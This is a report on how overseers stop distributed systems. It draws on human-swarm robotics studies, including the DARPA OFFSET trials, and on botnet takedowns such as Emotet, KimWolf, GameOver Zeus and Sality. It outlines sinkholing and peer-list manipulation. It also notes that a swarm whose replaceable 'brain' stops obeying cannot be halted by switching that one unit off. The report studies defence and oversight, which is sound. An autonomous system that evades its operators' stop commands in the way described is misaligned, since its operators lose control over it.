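*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier experiment that compared two ways of commanding a swarm. Thirty-two people steered simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots through a search task, in settings that ranged from open ground to cluttered and structured spaces. The robots could sense and communicate only locally. With *selection control*, the operator drew a box around some robots, as in a computer strategy game, and switched them to another behaviour. With *beacon control*, the operator placed a virtual marker, and any robot within range adopted the marker's behaviour for as long as it stayed there. Both methods offered the same set of behaviours.

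Selection control generally worked better and handled larger swarms better. On open ground, even a simple swarm with no human control outperformed the human-controlled ones. Complicated obstacles made the simple swarms do much worse, but the human-controlled swarms did about as well as before. Human-controlled swarms fell short of the task's benchmarks in every condition.

The weaker method, using beacons, has one advantage for an overseer. An operator has to know where a robot is to select it, but can broadcast a beacon's signal across an area without locating any robots. A halt signal could therefore stop robots that the operator has lost track of, if they come within range.

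Giving a person more influence also makes that person's mistakes more serious. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) warn in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* that an operator with full authority becomes a single point of failure, especially if misinformed or overwhelmed. They simulated 100 robots that chose a new base as honeybees choose a nest, by scouting sites and advertising the good ones. In most of the ten test environments, a majority of the robots settled on the best site. In two environments, about 70 per cent settled on a worse site because it was adequate and near the hub, while the best site was far away, beyond traps and obstacles. An operator could have corrected the robots' choice there if well informed, or led them away from the best site in other environments if badly informed.

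Crandall and colleagues propose *shared control', in which the robots weigh a human command along with the information they have gathered themselves. They hypothesize that fault tolerance falls as the operator's influence rises, but they have not measured this. Shared control makes sense for choosing between sites, but it would be dangerous for an emergency stop, which robots should not weigh against anything else.

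### When an early command does harm

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) identified one reason people can make swarms perform worse. After a command, the robots need time to settle into the new behaviour, and a second command that arrives too soon can disrupt them. Walker and colleagues call the benefit of leaving the swarm alone for a while *neglect benevolence*.

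A made-up example shows how waiting can save time. Some robots are gathering after a search, and the operator wants to send them to a site 150 seconds away. They are spread over 160 metres, and the job is complete only when all have arrived and are within ten metres of one another, so their spread has to halve four times. While gathering, they halve it every five seconds. Once they are told to travel, they close up much more slowly and need 60 seconds for each halving. If the operator waits *w* seconds before giving the order, the whole job takes

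*T*(*w*) = *w* + max(150, 240 − 12*w*)

seconds. An immediate order gives 240 seconds, because the robots reach the site still strung out and then have to draw together slowly. Waiting 7.5 seconds cuts the total to 157.5, which is the minimum. After that, each further second of waiting adds a second to the job, and with a wait of more than 90 seconds the operator would have done better not to wait at all.

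Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the effect formally and proved that it exists for a class of swarms whose motion follows linear equations. They also gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to send a command, since people are poor at judging it. However, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people changing the shape of a swarm's formation could come close to the best timing with practice. Participants did better when the display showed the quantities that the robots were bringing into agreement.

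A delayed link makes the judgement harder, because the operator sees the swarm as it was earlier. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, delay made people worse at steering a swarm towards targets, but a display that predicted the swarm's movements removed the effect. They also found evidence of neglect benevolence, which operators exploited in two equally successful ways, so there may be no single right way to time interventions.

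A swarm can receive a correction in one second but take minutes to settle into it, which complicates the measure of correction used so far, the time until every unit has the new policy. A supervisor who sees no improvement and sends another command too soon may set the swarm back further. The supervisor therefore needs to see both where the robots are and whether they are still converging.

Delaying a stop order has no benefit when each robot can stop safely by itself. Ordering a hundred drones back to one launch area is more like the case of the gathering robots, because an order that arrives while their routes cross could cause a jam. But if the swarm is hurting someone, even a well-timed delay would allow too much harm. This is a reason to give every robot a safe action it can take alone, such as hovering. This argument is an inference from the research on timing, which measured target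 searches and formation changes, not emergency stops.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, but in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied real machines. Their work was part of OFFSET, a programme on swarm tactics run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, their team deployed a mixed swarm of small drones and wheeled robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell. The swarm had to gather intelligence, find a target and secure it, while simulated hazards put many of the robots out of action.

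The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and could not see the real robots. In an Oregon State University article, Adams said that nobody could have driven so many robots by hand, and she compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play. The commander picked a tactic, such as surveying a building. A central program called the dispatcher usually chose suitable robots nearby and sent them instructions, and each robot then planned its own route. The system was therefore a hybrid, with a human at the top, a central program in the middle and considerable autonomy in the robots.

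The researchers estimated the commander's workload with a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Neural networks turned the readings into scores for several kinds of workload, including mental and physical effort. The combined score ranged from 0 to 100 and was updated every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. The commander also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

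Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377, or about 3 per cent, were in the overload range. The average was about 47 and the highest 70. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

Overload came in bursts. On the day important visitors watched, the plan was to launch all 91 physical robots at once. Many blocked one another, and the commander stepped in early to clear the jams instead of letting the robots resolve them as usual. In the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range. After the visitors left, the figure fell to about 5 per cent, even though the team had added 30 simulated vehicles.

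One commander described feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher's choice of robots. In shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the dispatcher assigned either kind. At one point the commander had to select only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. Delegation had kept the workload low, and when it failed, the commander had to attend to robots individually again.

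The day after the visit, a display problem delayed the commander's recall of some drones. The mobile network had been failing for an hour and a half, and gusts had reached 28 miles an hour, when the team launched a mission at 13:31 with 81 physical robots and 30 simulated ones. Almost at once, drones of an older model began falling from the sky. Colleagues urged a recall, but the headset display was not receiving data from the robots, so the commander could not send commands. The commander changed a communication port and started ordering the older drones back at 13:37. The robots could take off and carry out the plan autonomously, but recalling them still depended on one working display.

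These results do not show whether an ordinary operator could do the same. There were only two commanders, and both had been developing the system since 2017. Some shifts used only simulated vehicles because of rain, and the figure of about 100 robots often included simulated ones. The researchers could not measure visual workload because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used average values from a model instead. This is a serious limitation because the job is largely visual. The noise meter also failed during every shift. Stress probably raised the scores for physical effort, so the errors did not all understate the workload.

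A tolerable workload also does not show that oversight was good, because the study measured how hard the commanders were working, not how quickly they noticed a robot doing the wrong thing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* makes a related point about swarms in emergencies, that whether people formally stay in control matters less than whether they understand what is happening well enough to respond.

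The "single human" was the only person commanding the swarm, but other people watched for safety, changed batteries and ran the dispatcher. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five human roles in one OFFSET team: commander, operator, health engineer, field operations officer and field support. The commander in that team set the mission but did not command the robots directly.

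Losing a few robots may not make the supervisor's job feel easier either. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* reports two studies in which a total of 34 people monitored simulated drone swarms whose size changed between episodes. After a small decrease, people felt about as burdened as before, while a large change in either direction seemed to reset their sense of the workload. If this holds outside the laboratory, a stop order that halts only a few robots may leave the operator feeling just as burdened.

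### Centres that the robots can replace

Some hybrids let robots create a centre where they need one and dissolve it afterwards. Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, simulated 25 robots watching for events in an area 100 metres square. Each event needed 200 seconds of observation, or less if several robots shared the work. The robots started out wandering and could switch to a hierarchy in four steps:

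1. A robot that senses at least a set number of events around it, δ, stops and becomes the root of a "tree". A robot that senses fewer goes to observe them.
2. Wandering robots that come within radio range join the tree, each under the robot it has met.
3. Once a minute, the root moves the least useful robot at the edge of the tree to a busier spot.
4. Robots that see no events for long enough leave the tree and wander again, those at the edge first.

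The root collects observations from the robots in its tree and sends the operator one combined message. Lowering δ makes robots form trees more readily, so they spend less time independent and the swarm acts more centrally.

Kelly and colleagues compared this hybrid with a fully decentralised swarm and with a pure hierarchy, which always formed trees where events were dense enough. Robots typically took 42.1 seconds to observe an event in the decentralised swarm, 34.0 seconds in the hierarchy and 26.4 seconds in the hybrid. The hierarchy tended to form its trees in the wrong places, before the robots had learned where most events occurred. The hybrid with δ = 3 also sent the operator fewer messages than the decentralised swarm, 3.9 a second compared with 9.9.

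In return, the robots had to exchange more messages among themselves. The experiment had no human participants, so the number of messages is only a rough measure of mental load. Combined messages are easier to follow, but they can hide a single robot that is behaving oddly. An operator looking for a fault still needs a way to inspect individual robots.

In a *self-organising nervous system*, a design that Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, the whole swarm can share one temporary centre. The three drones in the sweep experiment's hybrid formation also organised themselves this way. As Jamshidpey and colleagues describe it, the robots link up into a tree and give up part of their autonomy to the robot at its root, called the *brain*. Reports travel up the tree, and the brain decides where to go. The robots directly below it position themselves according to its movements, and those further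 down follow the robots above them. If the brain fails, the others reorganise and another robot takes its place.

The sweep experiment suggests that this flexibility reduces performance only slightly. In trials without breakdowns, the hybrid formation visited 99.9 per cent of the cells, against 100 per cent for the central one, and took the same time. None of those trials disabled a brain, but Jamshidpey and colleagues report that Zhu's team showed the design surviving such failures in other missions and working with more than 100 robots.

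A replaceable brain is convenient for the overseer as long as it follows commands. The brain is the one robot that has the overview and can pass an order down the tree, but a different robot may take over that role during the mission. The overseer therefore has to address commands to the role rather than to a particular machine, and the robots need a way to check, perhaps by attestation, that a new brain runs approved software. If the brain stops following commands, switching it off does not stop the swarm, because another robot will take its place.

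## Botnets run from central servers

The supervisors in these experiments owned their robots and had a radio link to them. Police facing a botnet have to stop thousands or millions of machines without help from the criminals who command them or from the machines' owners, most of whom do not know their machines are infected. Botnet takedowns are therefore useful evidence about how well an outsider can stop a system.

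A botnet is a group of computers on which criminals have secretly installed a malicious program. Many of these computers are now cheap devices such as web cameras, home routers and television boxes. In a centrally run botnet, each computer contacts a *command-and-control server* and waits for orders. A typical order is to send a target more traffic than it can handle, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

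The program on each infected machine already contains the methods of attack, and the server only sends the orders. Taking down the server therefore stops new attacks but leaves the program on the machines.

Police can rarely step in during an attack. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* describes a record attack in September 2025 that lasted 69 seconds. Police instead target the channel used to control the botnet.

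### Seizing servers and redirecting machines

The program on an infected machine has to contact its server, so it often contains the server's domain name. Investigators who find the name by studying a copy of the program can ask a court to order the company that registered the domain to hand it over. They can also seize the server from the company that hosts it.

Network companies can act more quickly by null-routing a server, which means discarding all traffic to its address. Before the police operation of March 2026, the network company Lumen null-routed more than 550 servers of the Aisuru and KimWolf botnets in four months, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. This hampered the operators, but they evidently kept finding new servers.

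Cutting the connection also leaves the defenders unable to see which machines are infected. *Sinkholing* avoids this by redirecting the machines to a server that the defenders run:

1. The defenders take over the domain name and point it at their own server.
2. Infected machines contact that server as usual, but it gives them no orders to attack.
3. The server records the internet address and time of each contact.
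4. The defenders pass the addresses to national response teams, as Ireland's NCSC, the country's cyber security agency, describes, so that someone can tell the owners or clean the machines.

Defenders can sometimes take over a botnet's domain without going to court. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) describes how the security company, while investigating the Wainscot malware, noticed that the malware's domain was available to register. Censys registered it and pointed it at a sinkhole. Over two months, a single infected machine kept connecting from different internet addresses, so counting addresses would have overstated the number of infected machines. Counting addresses can just as easily understate the number, because several infected devices in one home usually share one address.

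The clean-up that is supposed to follow can take years. In May 2018, US authorities and companies sinkholed VPNFilter, malware that infected routers and similar equipment. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that distributes sinkhole data, was still sending daily reports on it in February 2022, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. The devices that remain infected still carry the policy, though they no longer receive the criminals' orders. The program has no lease or similar mechanism to make it expire, so criminals who regain the channel would also regain control of the machines.

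Central servers also make auditing easier. In December 2025 a Lumen employee noticed that one of the company's rented servers was commanding KimWolf and alerted investigators. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Peterson, 2026) reports that investigators then used a search warrant to obtain source code, records of thousands of attacks, and the addresses from which administrators had logged in. Peterson, an agent of the Pentagon's Defense Criminal Investigative Service, checked the attack records with several victims, who confirmed the dates and times. Collecting the same history from the infected television boxes would have been impractical.

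### The operation of 19 March 2026

On 19 March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. American investigators seized internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure, while Canadian and German police targeted the suspected operators. Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Google and Lumen were among more than 20 companies and organisations that helped.

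The four networks had issued well over 300,000 attack commands, about 200,000 of them from Aisuru. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reports that Aisuru's operators used it in October 2025 to start KimWolf, which could reach devices inside home networks that are normally shielded from the internet. Cloudflare, which protects websites against such attacks, linked the two networks to the largest attack recorded up to then. Kovacs reports in *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* that it peaked at 31.4 terabits per second. Traffic of 100 megabits per second, about 300,000 times less, is enough to overwhelm an ordinary website.

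Police searched the home of KimWolf's alleged operator in Ottawa on the day of the seizures. They arrested the 23-year-old on 20 May, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that he faces charges in Canada and the United States. CyberScoop wrote in August that Canada had extradited him. In an earlier interview with Krebs, he denied any involvement.

By the time of the arrest, KimWolf was running again. Security experts told Peterson that it was carrying out attacks of single-digit terabits per second, compared with about 30 at its height. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks later described a newer version that receives orders differently, so seizing a domain no longer cuts it off. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that this version had been active since February, a month before the seizures, and that it is unclear whether the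 original group runs it. So the seizures cannot have prompted the redesign, although years of earlier takedowns may have.

### Did the attacks fall?

Cloudflare's counts of the largest attacks rose steeply after the operation, then fell. Cloudflare (2026) stopped 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first half of the year: 130 in the first quarter, nearly all of which preceded the seizures, and 805 in the second. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 in the third quarter and suggested that the drop was "possibly a reflection" of the action against the four botnets.

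That explanation is weak. If the seizures had removed most of the capacity for such attacks, the decline should have come in April, but April was the peak month of the half-year for attack traffic. Even the third-quarter figure is nearly double the first-quarter one. Cloudflare offers another possible cause for the decline after April, a 21-country operation against services that sell attacks. Large attacks also don't always need a large botnet, because attackers can send small forged queries to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. Use of one such method grew almost sevenfold in the second quarter and nearly stopped in the third, a pattern similar to that of the largest attacks. Cloudflare does not connect the two, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

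*Attacks on Demand* (2026), by NETSCOUT, a company that sells network protection, found that very large attacks in the first half of 2026 were up 1,286 per cent on a year earlier. This confirms that 2026 was a bad year, but a half-year total doesn't separate the months before the seizures from those after. No measurement so far can rule out that the year would have been even worse without the operation.

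A fall in attacks would not prove that the botnets had shrunk, because their operators also rent out the machines as *proxies*. A proxy passes a customer's internet traffic through someone else's home connection, which hides where the traffic comes from. Peterson quotes a message from January 2026, which he attributes to the suspect, about dropping the attack functions because every attack made the proxies unresponsive. A botnet that dropped them would disappear from Cloudflare's attack counts even if all its machines were still infected.

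It is uncertain how many of the three million devices stayed infected. The Justice Department's figure dates from the month of the seizures, and the operation as announced cut communications but removed nothing from the devices. The only later number in Peterson's affidavit, "36.6m and counting", is a boast in a draft email attributed to the suspect, not a measurement. Some owners will have reset or replaced their devices, but a clean device can be infected again if it is still vulnerable. Rival botnets had already copied KimWolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices.

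The same thing had happened in August 2025, when police disrupted a botnet called RapperBot and Aisuru quickly expanded to fill the gap. On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and other companies had dismantled another botnet, made up of more than 1.3 million television boxes. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the boxes came with the malicious software already installed, so their owners had no clean earlier state to restore.

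### Emotet and the police update

Five years earlier, police had gone further with Emotet, a botnet of Windows computers that spread through infected email attachments. Its operators sold access to other criminals, who installed their own malware, including ransomware. American prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

In January 2021 police from eight countries, coordinated by Europol and its judicial counterpart Eurojust, took control of Emotet's several hundred servers around the world. Infected computers took commands from these servers and regularly fetched new versions of the program from them. Police put their own version on the servers. Computers that fetched it contacted police servers instead of the criminals', and on 25 April 2021 the police version deleted Emotet from those computers.

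The usual explanation for the three-month wait is that it gave organisations time to investigate. Emotet on a computer was a clue that other criminals might have used it to install worse malware, such as ransomware. The police update did not remove that other malware, so deleting Emotet at once would have left it in place and removed the clue that it was there.

The police corrected the infected computers as well as stopping them. They could do so only because Emotet's makers had built a way to replace the program on every machine from a few servers. The computers installed the police version because it came from the right servers, as the criminals' versions had. Central control helped the police here, but an intruder who captured the update servers of a car maker or a robot operator would gain the same power over every machine that trusts them. Police cannot use central servers to correct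 botnets such as Sality, whose machines pass orders among themselves.

Even Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. The police had removed the old version from infected computers, but they had not caught everyone able to build another botnet. The takedown still protected people from Emotet for ten months, and the new operators had to rebuild the network from almost nothing. By contrast, when a seizure leaves the program in place, whoever restores contact with the infected machines regains control of them.

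### Changing software on strangers' computers

The Emotet update altered more than a million computers without their owners' consent and mostly without their knowledge. Changing a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, so police need a specific legal power to do it. In Germany, whose federal police helped with the update, critics questioned whether a power to secure evidence also covers altering software on victims' machines. A warrant from one country's court does not normally authorise changes to computers in another, but an update placed on a botnet's server goes to every country where the botnet has machines.

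American authorities have moved towards acting on infected computers without their owners' consent. In 2011 the FBI obtained a court order to replace the servers of a botnet called Coreflood and tell the program to stop running. The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so the substitute server had to repeat the command each time. The FBI asked identified owners for written consent before deleting the program permanently. A 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure let a single judge authorise remote searches of infected computers across much of the country. In April 2021 the FBI deleted hackers' access tools from hundreds of email servers with a court's permission, and told the owners afterwards.

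The safety objection is that nobody can test an update on every machine that will receive it. An infected computer might control a factory line or a hospital scanner, and a deletion that works on most machines could crash that one, in which case the police would have caused the harm. The privacy objection is that a channel that can delete a program could also install one, and the owner has no practical way to check which happened.

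Defenders of remote clean-up reply that these computers are already under a stranger's control. Criminals use them to attack other people and can put ransomware on them at any moment. Asking a million owners first is unrealistic, as the years of VPNFilter reports suggest. Police can also keep the change small by using the malware's own delete function, if it has one, and testing it beforehand.

A later case addressed several of the objections. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned server address that computers infected with a worm called PlugX were still contacting. The worm had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent the command to all the infected computers, but instead offered to let national authorities decide for their own countries. The FBI tested the command, obtained warrants and by January 2025 had removed the worm from about 4,258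 computers in the United States. It then had internet providers notify the owners.

This country-by-country approach addresses jurisdiction and reduces the risk of damage, but it is slow, and machines stay infected in countries that do nothing. The case for remote deletion is strongest for malware like this, which has a tested delete command and can't easily reinfect a machine. The case is much weaker for KimWolf's television boxes, because they come from many makers, which makes testing harder, and a box that stays vulnerable after the deletion may soon join another botnet.

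## Botnets whose machines talk to one another

A *peer-to-peer botnet* has no central servers like Emotet's for police to take over. Each infected machine keeps a *peer list*, a short list of addresses of other infected machines, and regularly checks those machines for anything new. The criminals send an order to a few machines, and it spreads from machine to machine until most of the network has it. If police seize any one machine, the others keep working.

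### Many relays and one key

The orders still come from very few people. In most of these botnets, the operator signs each order with a secret key. Every infected machine carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, and ignores any order that fails the check. Storm, which appeared in 2007, had no such check, and researchers showed the next year that outsiders could make its machines run any program they chose. By late 2012, the operators of every active peer-to-peer botnet signed their orders, according to *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013), a comparison of these networks.

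Commands can therefore pass through many machines while the authority to issue them stays central. This could suit a legitimate owner, since a fleet of robots that relayed signed orders from neighbour to neighbour could receive its owner's stop order even while the owner's servers were down. It makes a botnet harder for police to stop, because they have no server to seize and cannot issue an order that the machines will obey. Rossow and colleagues note that one way round this is to capture the equipment on which the criminals prepare their commands and use it to order a clean-up.

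The weak point of these botnets is that a machine has to accept peers it has never met. Checking their identities would require a trusted central authority, which is hard to combine with a network that organises itself. A defender's computer can therefore join by posing as an infected machine and get onto other machines' peer lists. It cannot give orders, but it can record which machines contact it and sometimes change their peer lists.

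### Counting machines without a central record

Rossow and colleagues model a peer-to-peer botnet as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of machines and *E* contains an edge (*u*, *v*) whenever machine *u* has machine *v* on its peer list. A machine's *in-degree* is the number of other machines that list it. Some machines are reachable from outside. Others sit behind a firewall or home router, so they can contact their peers but unsolicited connections cannot reach them. A few are offline but still on another machine's peer list.

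Researchers can count the machines in two ways. A *crawler* requests peer lists from a few known machines, then repeats this with the machines on those lists. It never finds a machine that is on no peer list (an in-degree of zero), and only reachable machines respond to it. A *sensor* is a computer that the researchers add to the network and get onto as many peer lists as possible, so that other machines contact it. Suppose that eight of ten infected machines are behind home routers and that peer lists contain only reachable machines. The crawler finds two machines, while all ten contact a sensor that is on every list.

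The team placed sensors three weeks in advance to give them time to spread through the peer lists, then counted internet addresses over 24 hours in November 2012.

| Network | Addresses the crawler found | Addresses that contacted the sensor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 | 41 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 95,809 | 45 |
| GameOver Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 | 3.0 |
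| ZeroAccess, largest of four networks | 350,436 | 443,039 | 1.3 |

An investigator using only a crawler would have counted about 24,000 Sality addresses instead of about a million. The gap is small for ZeroAccess because its peer lists also include machines behind firewalls.

Even a good sensor counts addresses rather than machines, so its total can be too high or too low, as a sinkhole's can. Each GameOver Zeus machine has its own identifier, so the researchers could compare the number of identifiers with the number of addresses. Over 24 hours, the number of identifiers levelled off near 140,000, well below the number of addresses, and 19 per cent of the identifiers appeared at more than one address. Sality's machines do not normally exchange identifiers, so the researchers could not correct its count in the same way. The population also keeps changing, with up to 25,000 new GameOver Zeus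 infections a day.

This report has so far measured how well an overseer can watch a system by the share of its units the overseer can see. In a botnet whose machines talk to one another, that share is uncertain because the total number of machines is itself an estimate. When criminals keep central records, police can sometimes get the count from them. When the FBI acted against the Qakbot botnet in August 2023, it obtained the criminals' database, which Shadowserver describes as listing more than 700,000 infections in 230 countries.

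### Which networks resisted

Rossow and colleagues also built prototype attacks and tried them on live botnets. To sinkhole a network with no server, defenders have to change the peer lists until every machine lists at least one sinkhole and no other reachable machine. The graph then becomes a star with the defenders at its centre, which in effect gives them control of a network that was decentralised.

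A botnet tends to recover from an incomplete attack. In the team's tests on single machines, a reachable machine whose list of peers had been emptied soon recovered, because other machines still listed it and sent it new entries. A machine behind a firewall could stay cut off permanently unless it had a backup channel. Defenders can also split a botnet into isolated pieces without adding sinkholes, but they can then no longer monitor the machines and can rarely reverse the split. The researchers would do this only as a last resort.

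Kelihos, a spam botnet, and ZeroAccess were fairly easy targets. Defenders had already sinkholed two versions of Kelihos, in September 2011 and March 2012, but a third was running by the time of the study. GameOver Zeus and Sality were more resistant. GameOver Zeus blocked addresses that made contact too often and had a fallback channel for machines that lost contact with the network.

Sality resisted sinkholing with a reputation scheme. Each machine raises the scores of peers that respond correctly and lowers the scores of those that don't, and a newcomer can replace only low-scoring peers. The team's sinkholes earned high scores by following the protocol strictly. Removing genuine high-scoring machines was much harder, and the team found no way to remove those behind firewalls. They judged the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing". One co-author, Tillmann Werner of the security company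 CrowdStrike, worked on the operation that disrupted Sality 13 years later.

### GameOver Zeus in 2014

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* gives estimates of its size ranging from 500,000 to a million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. The multinational action against it was the first large success against a botnet that had survived similar earlier attempts.

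Krebs on Security (2014) interviewed two of the people who planned the operation, neither of whom wanted to be named. They had to deal with three parts of the botnet together:

- The ordinary infected machines, which exchanged peer lists and updates.
- A layer of *proxy nodes*, infected machines that the operators had picked to relay commands and stolen data.
- The fallback channel, a list of 1,000 new domain names that the program generated every week. A machine that could get no instructions from its peers worked through the list, looking for a site that the criminals had registered.

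Leaving out any one part would have given the criminals a way to regain control. During the first attempt, the defenders did not know about the proxy nodes, and the machines kept communicating through them. After each failure, the operators studied the attack and hardened the botnet. By 2014, the planners had been studying the botnet for two and a half years. One of them said the operators had sometimes overreacted and added features that the defenders could later use against them.

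The operation began at the end of May. The defenders redirected the peers and the proxy nodes to their own machines. The organisations that manage internet domains, including Russia's, helped keep the fallback names away from the criminals. American court orders authorised the substitute servers and let the FBI collect the addresses of the computers that contacted them. Police from more than ten countries took part.

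In a speech that Monday, the U.S. Department of Justice said that more than 300,000 computers had been freed over the weekend and that it expected more as people switched their machines on. It also said that the criminals had tried countermeasures in real time. However, one of the planners told Krebs on Security that he was surprised the criminals had not fought back. The two accounts do not fit together well, though he may have expected a bigger response. He also said that the defenders had trouble telling when they had gained control, because they could not see the whole network and had to infer this from the absence of changes over time.

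Computers that the operation had "freed" were still infected. According to Justice Department figures in CRN's *DOJ*, the number of infected systems fell by 31 per cent, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July. If it had kept falling by 31 per cent a month, more than 2,000 machines would still have been infected a year after the operation.

The criminals didn't wait that long. By about 10 July they were sending out new malware by spam, the journalist Gregg Keizer reported. According to the security company SecureWorks, the new version used a more centralised infrastructure. They may have chosen this because a central server is quicker to set up than a peer-to-peer network, but it also made them easier to disrupt again.

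### Sality in 2026

Sality first appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files. The peer-to-peer version dates from early 2008, so only about 18 of the botnet's 23 years are evidence of how long such a network can last. Its one function was to download other malware. For the last eight years, that was mainly EggJagger, which waits for the user to copy the address of a cryptocurrency wallet and replaces it with the criminal's. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that this brought in at least $150,000. The operator occasionally had other aims. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Sality attacked a web forum where people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv.

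On 31 August 2026 the defenders turned Sality's routine maintenance against it. Every 40 minutes, each infected machine checks whether the peers on its list are still online and eventually drops those that seem to be gone. CrowdStrike describes the operation in outline:

1. The defenders interfered with these checks so that machines dropped genuine peers from their lists.
2. They put their own sinkholes in the empty places.
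3. They started with the *super peers*, the reachable machines that carried most of the network's communication.
4. Most infected machines were behind firewalls or routers, where the defenders could not contact them. The sinkholes waited for each of these machines to check in and then emptied its list.
5. Police and companies meanwhile took down the web addresses that hosted Sality's malware, since a machine that had already received those addresses could otherwise still have downloaded from them.

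The fourth step covers the machines that had defeated the researchers in 2013. It also means nobody could set the stopping time in advance, because a computer switched off for a month does not check in during that time.

Sality also had no practical update channel, which helped the defenders. Because the program spreads by attaching itself to files, a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet instead of upgrading it. The two networks that Rossow and colleagues measured are consistent with this. Version 4 fixed a serious flaw in version 3, yet it formed a separate network with about a tenth as many addresses. In an ordinary fleet, a policy that nobody can replace is a problem for the overseer, but here it hindered the criminal and let the defenders study the same weaknesses for years without fear of a patch.

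The Justice Department, the FBI and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service seized domains in the United States while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. CrowdStrike ran the sinkholes, and Shadowserver is helping internet providers and national response teams find the victims. Europol and Eurojust supported the operation. Europol had been coordinating work against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the last weeks before the operation, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026).

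Press reports gave very different sizes for the botnet, because the figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 11 million | Distinct internet addresses linked to Sality over its whole life |
| Up to 1 million | Infected machines at the peak, according to Europol |
| About 1,008,000 | Addresses that contacted the researchers' sensors in 24 hours in November 2012 |
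| More than 15,000 | Infected machines still connected at the time of the disruption |

Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reported the 11 million addresses as 11 million devices. That is almost certainly too many, since one computer can use dozens of addresses over the years. Europol's peak figure is close to the sensor count from 2012. If it is based on a similar count of addresses, the number of machines could have been lower or higher than that figure.

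The botnet had therefore shrunk by more than 98 per cent from Europol's peak figure of 1,000,000 machines before anyone cut it off, so the operation deserves credit only for the last 15,000. People replacing old computers probably caused most of the earlier decline, although nobody seems to have measured the causes.

### What stayed on the machines

All 15,000 machines were leftover units on the day of the operation. They could no longer receive orders or new malware from the operator, but the operation deleted nothing. CrowdStrike warns that malware already on the machines remains active. EggJagger, for example, may well keep redirecting payments, since it can replace wallet addresses without new orders. Sality can still copy itself onto shared drives and USB sticks, which it has always done without the operator's help.

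The police sent Emotet's machines a delete command, but the defenders could not do the same with Sality, because its machines accept only what the operator has signed. Each owner has to remove the program, and those who hadn't noticed it in years may need to be persuaded. However, the defenders can now use the sinkholes to see which addresses still have infected machines behind them, which was hard to do while the network worked as designed.

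The operator is still at large. Martin reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (2026) that authorities announced no arrests and that it is unclear whether the operator will try to rebuild. CrowdStrike says the machines behind firewalls are permanently isolated, but The Next Web cautions in *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026) that criminals have rebuilt other botnets. The operator presumably still has the signing keys, so he could command any infected machine he managed to reach again.

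### How much harder than seizing a server

KimWolf started in October 2025, so investigators had less than six months to prepare before they seized its servers in March 2026. Defenders needed two and a half years for GameOver Zeus. Police worked on Sality for nine years, though surely not full time, and Werner called it the most complex botnet takeover CrowdStrike had ever done. Much of the extra effort goes into reverse-engineering the malware to learn how the machines communicate, and little of that work carries over from one botnet to the next.

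Timing also matters more when disrupting a peer-to-peer botnet. Discarding traffic to KimWolf's servers a few at a time at least hampered its operators, but discarding traffic to a few machines in a peer-to-peer network achieves almost nothing, because neighbouring machines repair the damage.

The leftover machines differ less than one might expect, because the March seizures also left the malware in place. Police do better when they can take over an update channel, as they did with Emotet.

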